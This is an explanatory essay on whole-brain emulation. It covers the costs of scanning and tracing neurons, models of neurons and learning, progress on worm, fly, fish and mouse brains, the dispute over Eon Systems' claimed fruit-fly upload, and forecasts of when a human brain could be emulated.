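At two bytes per voxel, the images of one human brain would take up about 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. But researchers have compressed brain images by a factor of up to 128 and still traced the neurons accurately. The same factor would reduce the images of a human brain to about 19 exabytes, which a few very large data centres could hold.

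Tracing is harder because software has to follow each fibre from one image to the next, and a fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. One mistake can split a neuron in two or merge it with its neighbour, and human proofreaders have to find the error. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate of 40 hours to correct the nearby branches of a single pyramidal neuron in the mouse cortex, one of the most difficult cell types. At that rate, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take 640 billion hours. PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research, made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. With the same speedup, proofreading the human cortex would still occupy nearly four million people for a year.

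That overstates the problem if other cortical cells are simpler, but it shows that proofreading has to become almost fully automatic. Schons reports that many experts expect this soon. An alternative is to make the neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins. When a slice is damaged, software can use these combinations to match the loose ends of each neuron. In a test on mouse tissue, using 18 proteins made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But a neuron can only make these proteins while it is alive, so a person would need a kind of gene therapy before the scan. One of the more promising viruses reaches only 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the blood.

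### Rules for milliseconds and seconds

The fastest rules are the best understood. The simplest common model of a neuron treats the cell as a leaky container for electric charge:

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + RI

Here u is the cell's voltage, u₀ is its resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the cell's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. Signals that arrive close together can make the neuron fire, but if the same signals are spread out, their charge leaks away before it adds up.

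More detailed models simulate the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell membrane, using equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Others divide the cell into compartments, so that a signal on a distant branch can behave differently from one near the cell body. Experimenters have tested such models against real neurons for decades. They don't yet know how simple a faithful model can be, but they can investigate that in small animals whose connectomes are complete.

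Synapses temporarily weaken or strengthen with use, over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. In a standard model, each synapse has a limited supply of transmitter. If every spike releases half of what remains, three spikes in quick succession release a half, a quarter and an eighth of the original supply, and a pause lets the synapse refill. This model fits laboratory measurements well.

### Why learning is the hard part

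The changes that store memories last much longer. Synapses undergo lasting changes in strength over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new connections and prune old ones over days and weeks. Most existing brain models leave out these slower changes, so their connections stay fixed.

An accountant emulated with fixed lasting connections would still know tax law, because the scan recorded the connections that store it. She would forget a new email once the relevant neurons fell quiet and the short-term changes faded, because the emulation could not alter the lasting connections needed to store a new memory. A language model can be useful with fixed connections because its developers trained it beforehand, but a brain has no separate training stage and learns with the same synapses it uses to think.

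Adding plasticity to an emulation requires finding the rules that govern it, but the best imaging methods can't capture plasticity as it happens. To learn how an hour of experience changes a synapse, a researcher would want to see the synapse before and after. Electron and expansion microscopy can show it in full detail only once, because they require a dead brain. Comparing a trained mouse's brain with an untrained one's doesn't solve this, since the two were wired differently before the training. Researchers can repeatedly measure living neurons in a dish or a slice of tissue, but those cells are cut off from the normal activity of a brain.

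Researchers' existing rules come largely from such experiments. Under one of the best-known rules, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires up to a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The basic version fails when neurons fire in rapid bursts, but more complicated versions correct for that. No one knows whether any of them would stay accurate over months of ordinary life, with its sleep, stress and hormones.

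Errors in these rules could build up. If a faulty rule made a synapse 1% too strong each day, and the error compounded, the synapse would be about 38 times its correct strength after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that limit such runaway growth, but an emulation would need the right rules for those too.

Drugs give some idea of what a modest error in an emulation's chemistry might do. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories, and common antidepressants change how people respond to emotional events, so a person can change noticeably while every connection in the brain's wiring diagram stays in place. People can also lose a large amount of brain tissue and still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might therefore be coherent and recognisable but learn badly or have a different temperament. This evidence is indirect. The drugs alter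 moment-to-moment signalling as well as learning, so their effects don't show how accurate the learning rules must be.

### What finding the rules might cost

One way to find the rules is to grow many kinds of neuron in dishes, give each a known pattern of stimulation, then preserve it and examine its molecules. Each experiment shows how one type of neuron, in one starting state, changes over one period of time. Because the examination kills the cell, measuring the changes after an hour and after a day requires two cells.

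The total cost depends mainly on how many experiments are needed, which nobody knows. As a rough guess, each experiment might cost $50 to $100 with automated cell culture and imaging. At that price, a million experiments would cost $50 million to $100 million, which is little compared with the price of the microscopes. A hundred million experiments would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the fast microscopes, and ten billion would cost $500 billion to $1 trillion.

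Small changes in assumptions can greatly change the number of experiments needed. If there were 1,000 types of neuron and each needed testing under 1,000 conditions, a million experiments would be enough. But if the rules also depended on five chemical signals, and each had to be tried at ten strengths in every combination, each type would need testing under 100,000 conditions, for a total of a hundred million experiments. More money wouldn't remove all of the delay either, because neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature.

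Researchers could try to calculate the rules from the underlying chemistry instead. Simulations that follow every atom usually cover a few microseconds at most, and an hour of learning is about a billion times longer. Coarser simulations that track whole molecules can cover longer periods, but researchers would still have to check them against living cells.

Most of this might be a one-time expense. People differ mainly in their wiring, so general rules for human neurons could be reused in many emulations, with adjustments for genetic differences in the proteins involved. But scanning has to be repeated for each person. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, combining data from many brains.

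Checking a human emulation would also be difficult. Without a recording of the original brain's activity to compare against, a team would have to judge it largely by its behaviour. A fault in how it handles conversation might show up within minutes, but one in the rules that act over months would take months to appear if the emulation ran at human speed. By then, the team might have copied it many times.

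## Has any animal's brain been emulated?

Nobody has convincingly emulated any animal's whole brain, although one model of the fruit fly comes close to the minimum conditions for an emulation. Small animals are the best way to test the method because researchers can record a living brain, scan the same brain afterwards and check a model against both. The table shows progress up to September 2025, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

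| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | About 100 neurons |

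### The worm

John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, in 1986. The work took some 15 years and included tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. Critics of brain emulation often ask why there is still no working emulation of the worm's roughly 300 neurons when the diagram has been available for so long.

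This is partly because the diagram doesn't show what the neurons do, and the worm is surprisingly hard to record. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. One of the best datasets covers about 150 neurons in each of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two images a second.

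Most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than the usual spikes. These voltages depend on each cell's ion channels, which researchers have measured in only a few cells. Many signals also bypass the wiring, because a neuron can release small proteins called neuropeptides that reach cells it has no synapse with. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that researchers would not have predicted from the wiring diagram. None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

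Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may match neither worm.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. Its neurons drive its muscles, but the body sends nothing back to the neurons. BAAIWorm, released by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, adds feedback from the body. It has 136 neurons, each divided into many small compartments with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles. The worm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag, sensing the change in concentration as it goes. When the team removed the connections between neurons, the worm could no longer move forward properly.

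BAAIWorm includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces one kind of behaviour. Its builders checked their neuron models against electrical recordings from only five cells, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The resemblance therefore comes partly from the fitting, and other synapse settings might have produced it too.

Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks to predict worm activity directly, using recordings from 284 worms. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based on how quickly errors fell as data increased.

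### The fruit fly

The fly has the best combination of a complete map and a working model. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of proofreading. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the connectome into a simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

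The team modelled each neuron as a leaky container of charge. A spike pushes each connected neuron towards or away from its firing threshold, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction depends on which neurotransmitter the first neuron releases, which software predicted from the microscope images. Every neuron has the same electrical settings, taken from earlier studies. The team adjusted only one number, the strength shared by all synapses. At the value they chose, a resting neuron fires if a spike reaches it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

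The team mainly tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a cell called motor neuron 9 lifts the base of the tube. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, motor neuron 9 fired in every run. It fired in only one of 100 versions in which they had randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections. This is good evidence that the particular wiring matters, and that a very crude neuron model can capture some of its effects.

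They then compared the model with live flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time and watching whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would have this effect, and ten of them did. Four of the 95 types it had ruled out also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of 106 types, or 95%. But always guessing "no effect" would have scored 87%, because only 14 types made the proboscis lift. A more informative result is that the model identified ten of those 14 with just one false alarm.

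The model also predicted, to researchers' surprise, that taste neurons called Ir94e suppress feeding unless the sugar signal is strong. These neurons respond to low levels of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to food. Experiments on live flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

The second test was grooming. Flies brush their antennae when sensors there detect movement, and the model correctly identified the few neurons known to control this behavior. Two groups of sensors connect directly to one of those neurons, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively, but the model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly. Recordings from flies confirmed this. Counting only the direct synapses would not have predicted the result, because other neurons appear to block the second group's signal.

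Overall, 91% of the model's 164 tested predictions were correct, or 84% without the experiment on 106 cell types. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. This is probably why the model missed a cell type called Phantom. It also missed Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides. The model does not simulate hunger, hormones, learning or direct electrical connections between cells.

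The model includes just over 90% of the brain's neurons, which meets only the lower of Zanichelli and colleagues' two thresholds for a whole brain. It also gives all neurons the same electrical properties, so it falls short on the diversity of cell types.

### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. Coloured dots representing brain activity flicker beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), published on 8 March, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", a claim that millions of people saw.

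The 91% is the share of the 2024 study's 164 predictions that were correct. The study, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon, used a brain model with no body. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions were about whether activating one type of neuron would lift the proboscis. The figure does not measure how closely the virtual fly walks, grooms or feeds like a real one. Wissner-Gross's announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave 95% for motor behaviour, the same score as the experiment on 106 neuron types.

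Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explained that the demonstration joined together existing components. The brain was the 2024 model, with a separate published model of the fly's visual system feeding into it. The body was NeuroMechFly, an anatomical model with 87 joints, moving in a physics simulator. The program repeated the following cycle every 15 milliseconds:

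1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the instructions, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the dispute is about the last two steps. A real fly has more than 1,000 command neurons of this kind, and a nerve cord that turns their signals into leg movements. Eon used a handful of these neurons, chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body, and moved the legs with controllers already trained to imitate real flies. Eon described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

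Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called the video misleading. He pointed out that researchers have the fly's wiring but lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and he expects a true fly upload to take years or decades. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argued that the video would look much the same if the brain were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

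The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, made a related objection in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that a body with built-in walking can turn almost any signal, even random numbers, into something that looks like a fly. This is convincing for the gait but less convincing for the route to the food, because random steering would not reliably lead there. However, a simple rule for following a taste would, so reaching the banana is still weak evidence about the brain model.

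Work at the Janelia research campus in Virginia supports the critics. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies along complex paths, controlled by a neural network trained on recordings of real flies. The network isn't built from a fly's connectome, which shows that lifelike movement can come entirely from training.

Eon argued in its defence that uploading comes in degrees. Andregg told The Verge that he doesn't think of it as "a binary concept", and an adviser who helped found the company called the result a "partial upload". The adviser also argued that the experiment could have failed, because simple neurons connected according to a real wiring diagram might have produced nothing like a fly's behaviour. That is a fair point, but it mainly supports the 2024 study, which had already shown this without a body. Zeleznikow-Johnston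 objected that if the virtual fly is a partial upload, so are the 2024 model and any other brain model that uses some real anatomy.

"Partial emulation" would be a reasonable description, since the model reproduces some of the causes of a fly's behaviour. "Upload" suggests that a particular animal has been transferred to a computer, but nobody tested whether the virtual fly kept any habit or memory of the fly whose brain was scanned, and Andregg acknowledged that it can't form new long-term memories. Eon Systems wrote that the work does not prove that wiring alone can recover everything a fly does.

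One weakness of Eon's demonstration is that it had no wiring for the nerve cord, because FlyWire covers only the brain. In 2025 Berg and colleagues, working at Janelia and Cambridge, released a fully proofread connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons. A model built on it could simulate how a command travels from the brain to the motor neurons that move the legs, without a trained walking controller in between. Its builders would still have to work out how those motor neurons act on the muscles.

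### A fish with both kinds of data

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can observe activity in most of the brain with a microscope. The ZAPBench dataset, published by Lueckmann and colleagues in 2025, contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one larva. The fish's head was held still in gel while it saw moving patterns, flashes and changes in light. Electrodes recorded the signals to its tail, and the display moved in response, as though the fish were swimming.

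The researchers then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome in about a year. Having both wiring and activity data from the same brain would let modellers test how much of the activity they can predict from the wiring, without differences between individuals affecting the result.

The recording captures about one image a second, while the fastest neurons in the larva change around a hundred times faster. The models trained on it so far are also purely statistical. One team trained a network on the raw video to predict the next images of brain activity. It did well over short periods but had trouble with longer ones, and training it on two other fish beforehand didn't help. The network doesn't include the fish's wiring, body or surroundings, so it is more a simulation of the recording than an emulation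 of the fish.

A smaller study shows how a wiring map could help predict neural activity. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish larva's brainstem, part of which holds the eyes steady. They used the connections to build a very simple model and predict how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position. The predictions matched the spread of responses that researchers had recorded in 20 other fish.

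### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The MICrONS project did something similar for a small piece of a mammal's brain. Over 14 sessions, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. They then scanned a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, but people had checked only about 1,700 of the long output fibres by January 2025.

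The piece can't be run as a miniature brain. Many of its inputs come from neurons outside the cube, and the scan shows only the part of their fibres that lies inside it. Modellers would have to invent the missing signals or estimate them from recordings.

Larger models of rodent cortex rely on estimated wiring. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail, but connected them mainly according to which branches passed close to each other. A model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute, with about 230,000 neurons, reproduced the firing rates seen in real mice. A later study found that the model did not match a different electrical measurement, and the researchers had to change the connections, so a model can evidently produce the right firing rates with the wrong wiring.

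Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, without using data on how the neurons were wired. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to videos it had not been trained on. They could adapt it to a new mouse by retraining only its input and output stages. The network is useful for studying vision, but no part of it corresponds to the synapses of a particular mouse.

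### Simulations as large as a human brain

The Fudan simulation has as many neurons as a human brain, but it is much further from an emulation than the fly model is. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*) had no map of the connections between individual neurons, so they divided one researcher's MRI scan into about 24,000 small blocks and estimated how strongly each pair of blocks was connected. The program then chose the connections between neurons at random, in proportion to those estimates.

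The team compared the model with fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough sign of brain activity. For a brain at rest, the correlation averaged 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). But the team had continually adjusted the model's synapses to follow the same signal, so the high figure mostly shows that the adjustment worked. Each block of cortex also contains more than 800,000 simulated neurons on average, and a block's total activity could be right even if every neuron in it behaved wrongly.

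A harder test used scans taken while the same person rated how pleasant some pictures were. The team fitted the model's input to the scan of his primary visual area, then let the activity spread through the simulated brain. The correlation between simulated and real activity averaged 0.53 across the brain. A formula trained on his real brain activity could also estimate his ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.58 over 30 pictures. The model's activity therefore retained some information about the pictures, but that information came from a recording of his own response to them, so the model was not itself viewing or judging the pictures.

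An earlier simulation on Japan's K supercomputer modeled 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and ran 578 times slower than real time. It reproduced the firing of some cells during a reflex eye movement. Both projects were valuable mainly as tests of hardware.

### What would a fair test require?

Carboncopies suggests asking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass signals as a real one, changes state in the same way, and carries an individual fly's memories. Zanichelli and colleagues also want models to predict what happens when an experimenter interferes with the brain. Together, these proposals could form a test that a script or a well-trained body would be unlikely to pass.

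Researchers could use flies' turning preferences to test whether an emulation reproduces an individual animal. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right, and the preference lasts for days. One team could measure ten flies with strong preferences and scan their brains. A second team, which doesn't know the results, could then build an emulation of each fly and predict its preferred direction. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024. If the emulations failed, either the models were poor or the scans had missed whatever causes the preference. A similar experiment could test memory by training some animals to avoid a smell and others to approach it before the scan.

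A test should use the same body in every trial and compare the brain model with substitutes, such as a short script, a trained network, the same connectome with shuffled connection strengths, and the connectome of a different fly. If the script does as well as the brain model, the task is too easy. If another fly's connectome does as well, the model may have captured the species but not the individual.

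The model's neurons should also behave like the animal's. Researchers could record the living brain, withhold part of the recording and test whether the model predicts it, including how the brain responds when they silence a neuron or activate one with light. In keeping with Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, the model should differ from the fly no more than the fly differs from itself on repeated trials.

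Finally, the test should last long enough for learning to matter. The 2024 fly model could do well in a test lasting a few seconds, but it would fail one that required it to remember a bad smell an hour later.

All of this has to be planned before the scan, because the scan destroys the brain. Modellers can't record any more responses from the ZAPBench larva to compare with a model. If they need to know what happens when a certain neuron is silenced, they will have to start again with another fish.

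## When could human emulation arrive without advanced AI?

If AI doesn't greatly speed up neuroscience, forecasts of the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to well into the next century. Forecasters based these dates on simulations of how the necessary technologies might mature, surveys of neuroscientists, estimates of what the work would cost, and past trends. They disagree largely because they define emulation differently and expect the cost of mapping a brain to fall at different rates.

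### A model that waits for the slowest technology

A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 possible histories this way. In each one, emulation arrives as soon as computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready:

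T(emulation) = max(T(computing), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

To find the computing date, the program picks a level of detail, usually close to a model of each neuron's electrical workings, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then projects computing power per dollar from a curve fitted to a random sample of historical data, and finds the year when the budget buys enough. Serious work on scanning starts at a random point in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about a decade. Work on turning scans into running models starts at the same time, but Sandberg gives its duration a much wider spread because he sees no good way to estimate how long such an open-ended problem will take.

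Waiting for the slowest of the three technologies delays emulation substantially. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three were ready would be only 12.5%. The delay is smaller in Sandberg's model because scanning and neuroscience share a starting date.

In the runs of Sandberg's model where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064. Emulation arrives by 2053 in a quarter of these runs, by 2080 in three-quarters, and before 2040 in 2.4%. In the other 20% of runs, computing levels off before it is powerful enough. Counting those runs lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 to 40% and moves the date at which it reaches 50% to around 2070. The model assumes that brain emulation is possible. Sandberg advises taking its predictions with "a great deal of salt", because they largely combine his own guesses.

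The result is sensitive to assumptions about future computing. With a different set of historical data, the median is earlier, at 2059, but 51% of runs never succeed. In *Computing cost floor soon*, a response to an early version, Robin Hanson objected that Sandberg's curve has the cost of computing reach a permanent floor by about 2040. In a later version Sandberg also tried a curve with no floor, but the median moved later, to 2115, because that curve followed the slow long-run trend in computing and missed the faster improvement after 2000.

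Computing is the last technology to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's main runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. That ranking now looks out of date, since a shortage of data limits today's brain models more than a shortage of processors does. Dropping the computing requirement would bring the forecast forward, but the new date would depend even more on guesses about scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg allowed a decade for scanning, based on projects like sequencing the human genome, but scanning a human brain may be a much larger job.

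How much warning people would get also depends on whether computing, scanning or neuroscience is ready last. If computing came last, researchers would probably emulate small animals first and then wait for hardware that could run a human brain. Early human emulations might use more power than the world's electricity production, as they do in some model runs. If neuroscience came last, emulation could arrive suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers were already cheap enough to run many copies. In a quarter of the runs limited by scanning or neuroscience, $1 million would pay for billions of emulations, though Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take such extreme cases.

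### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had an abstract at a recent conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rates were low, at 12% for the first group and 7% for the second. People with a special interest in emulation probably weren't much more likely to respond, because the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory.

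The survey asked by which year someone would have emulated at least one roundworm, one mouse and one human. Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident this would have happened. The table shows the median answers.

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

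The dates for human emulation are imprecise because participants had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of "2125" could mean any date from about 2110 to 2137. The question also included no assumption about AI, so some participants may have allowed for AI doing much of the research. Their dates without AI would then be later.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors required the emulation's behaviour to be indistinguishable from the original's. Even by this strict standard, most participants thought emulating a human might be possible, and only about 10% put the chance that it would ever happen below one in ten.

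The surveyed researchers were less sure that a dead brain contains enough information. The survey asked whether an emulation based on a perfectly preserved animal brain, plus recordings from other members of its species, could in theory reproduce the original animal's long-term memories. The median probability was 40%, rising to 62% if the same animal's brain cells had also been recorded while it was alive. The lower figure is more relevant to humans, because nobody can record most of the cells in a living human brain.

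### Pricing a mouse and then a human

The medical charity Wellcome estimated in 2023 what it would take to map all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, 20 electron microscopes would run for about five years, costing $200 million to $300 million, and people would then correct the tracing for another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024) gives a similar breakdown and adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons automatically. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) scales Wellcome's figures up by brain volume and gets $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human brain. The upper figure is about two years of US economic output.

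Schons writes that he found brain emulation absurd when he first saw projections like these. He now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and AI tools for tracing neurons. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that the first mouse map would cost in the "low hundreds of millions". Both figures are a small fraction of Wellcome's estimate. However, no one has tested the new methods together on a whole mouse brain.

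He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young fish, within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. A human emulation would follow by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions.

Schons calls these budgets and timelines optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, which takes his range to the end of the century. He forecasts only a generic brain and gives no date for emulating a particular person.

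Emulating even a generic human brain requires prices to fall. At today's prices for microscopes and data storage, Schons estimates that the first human map alone would cost about $100 billion, more than his budget for the whole emulation. A separate calculation gives a similar figure. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) considers spending $100 million on microscopes that cost $250,000 each. These would take under four years to image a mouse brain and about 9,000 years to image a human one. Imaging the human brain in ten years would therefore require 900 times as many microscopes, which would cost $90 billion.

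Eon Systems says it aims to emulate a mouse within two years, a much faster schedule. A programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and Schons allows five years for a full map even with the new methods. To meet its schedule, Eon would need either a scanning method far faster than any yet demonstrated or a looser definition of emulation, like the one it used for its virtual fly.

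### Forecasting platforms

By October 2025, 173 volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). Their median forecast was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. On a related question, the median forecast for the cost of one hour of experience for the first emulated human was $7,620, which suggests forecasters expect the first emulation to be a scientific demonstration rather than a cheap worker.

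The 2073 date isn't a forecast for a world without advanced AI. Many of those who answered the date question probably assumed that AI would help, since Metaculus users evidently expect AI to come first. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation will be the first kind of human-level digital intelligence. The question resolves as yes only if the emulated human is functioning, lasting and sane, and arrives before any other digital system that can match most or all core human abilities. If neither exists by 2060, it resolves as ambiguous.

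A question on the betting site Manifold, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, excludes help from advanced AI. It stood at 38%, almost twice the 20% that Sandberg's model implies for 2053 once failed runs are counted, but very few people have traded on it. The market pays out if someone emulates a human brain before 2053 and no other human-level AI exists yet. The rule leaves open whether the arrival of AGI would cancel the bets or make the answer no. If it would make the answer no, traders who expected AGI soon should offer a very low price, however feasible they thought emulation was.

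The table compares the main forecasts. It shows that they concern somewhat different achievements, and that only Sandberg's leaves AI out altogether.

| Forecast | First human emulation | What counts | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's model | 2064, if ever | A working model of one scanned brain | None considered |
| Survey of neuroscientists | 2125 | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | Up to each participant |
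| Schons's estimate | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic human brain | Some, but no large speed-up |
| Metaculus | 2073 | Emulation of a full human brain | Up to each forecaster |

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the mid-2040s as the earliest plausible date for human emulation without AGI, and notes that such forecasts often concern only a few seconds of simulated activity. An emulation that ran for a few seconds would be a great scientific achievement, but it wouldn't run long enough to do even a short task such as answering an email.

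### One set of prices, two dates

Another way to forecast emulation is to extrapolate the falling cost of mapping a neuron. Schons reports that the first roundworm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. If the second figure dates from 2024, the cost fell 165-fold in 38 years, halving every 5.2 years on average.

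Schons calculates that a human map would cost about $1 billion if the price fell to one cent per neuron. The price would have to halve another 13.3 times to fall from $100 to one cent. At 5.2 years per halving, that would take 69 years, until about 2093.

A summary by Zanichelli and colleagues instead projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would be a hundredfold fall in six years, halving every 11 months. At that pace, the cost would reach one cent in 2036.

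| Cost per neuron | What a map would cost | If the 1986–2024 trend continues | If the projection to 2030 continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Mouse: $700 million | 2041 | 2027 |
| $1 | Human: $86 billion | 2058 | 2030 |
| $0.10 | Human: $8.6 billion | 2075 | 2033 |
| $0.01 | Human: $860 million | 2093 | 2036 |

The two trends start from the same price in 2024 but reach one cent 57 years apart. There are too few data points to tell which is right. Zanichelli and colleagues built their cost chart from three projects, on the worm, the fly and the zebrafish, plus experts' estimates of current costs. The slower trend is an average over four decades, much of which passed before software could trace neurons well. The faster one assumes that new tools will work on whole brains as they have on small samples. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that nobody can yet draw a precise trendline for improvements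 in tracing, because published methods differ in computing power, image quality and the kind of neuron traced.

There is good reason to expect the cost of mapping a neuron to drop suddenly, but also to doubt that it would keep dropping. Wellcome's estimate works out at roughly $100 to $300 per mouse neuron, nearly all of it for human proofreading. Automating proofreading could bring the cost down to a few dollars within years. That saving can happen only once, and most of the remaining cost would be imaging. At Wellcome's prices, imaging costs $3 or $4 per mouse neuron and about twice as much per human neuron, because human neurons are more spread out. Even with free proofreading, imaging would have to become several hundred times cheaper to map a neuron for one cent. The hypothetical microscope that combines the speed of ExA-SPIM with the resolution of LICONN might reduce the equipment cost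 to about four cents per human neuron.

The starting price of $100 per neuron is also doubtful because it comes from small animals, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. Starting the slower trend from $1,000 would delay every projected date for a human brain map by 17 years, and a map at one cent per neuron would arrive in about 2110.

The budget matters just as much. Schons's one-cent target assumes a human map must cost no more than $1 billion, but the summary by Zanichelli and colleagues uses a budget of $100 billion, or a little over $1 per neuron. On the slower trend, a government willing to spend that much could have its map in the late 2050s, more than 30 years sooner than with $1 billion. A date near 2036 requires imaging to keep improving rapidly, while a date in the 2090s assumes slow progress and a modest budget. If AI research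 stalls, a human map between 2045 and 2075 seems more likely than either extreme, though three projects are very weak evidence for any range.

These trends also help explain the disagreement over how long it would take to get from emulating a mouse to emulating a human. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. It would take 53 years on the slower trend, and nine on the faster one, before the same money could map that many more neurons. The surveyed neuroscientists' median dates for the two emulations are 60 years apart, while Schons expects a gap of 10 to 20 years, partly because he assumes a much larger budget for the human.

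### A map is not an emulation

The dates in the cost table are all for mapping a brain, and going from a map to an emulation can take decades. Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for 40 years and still haven't emulated it. If they succeed in 2045, as the surveyed neuroscientists predict, the gap will be almost 60 years.

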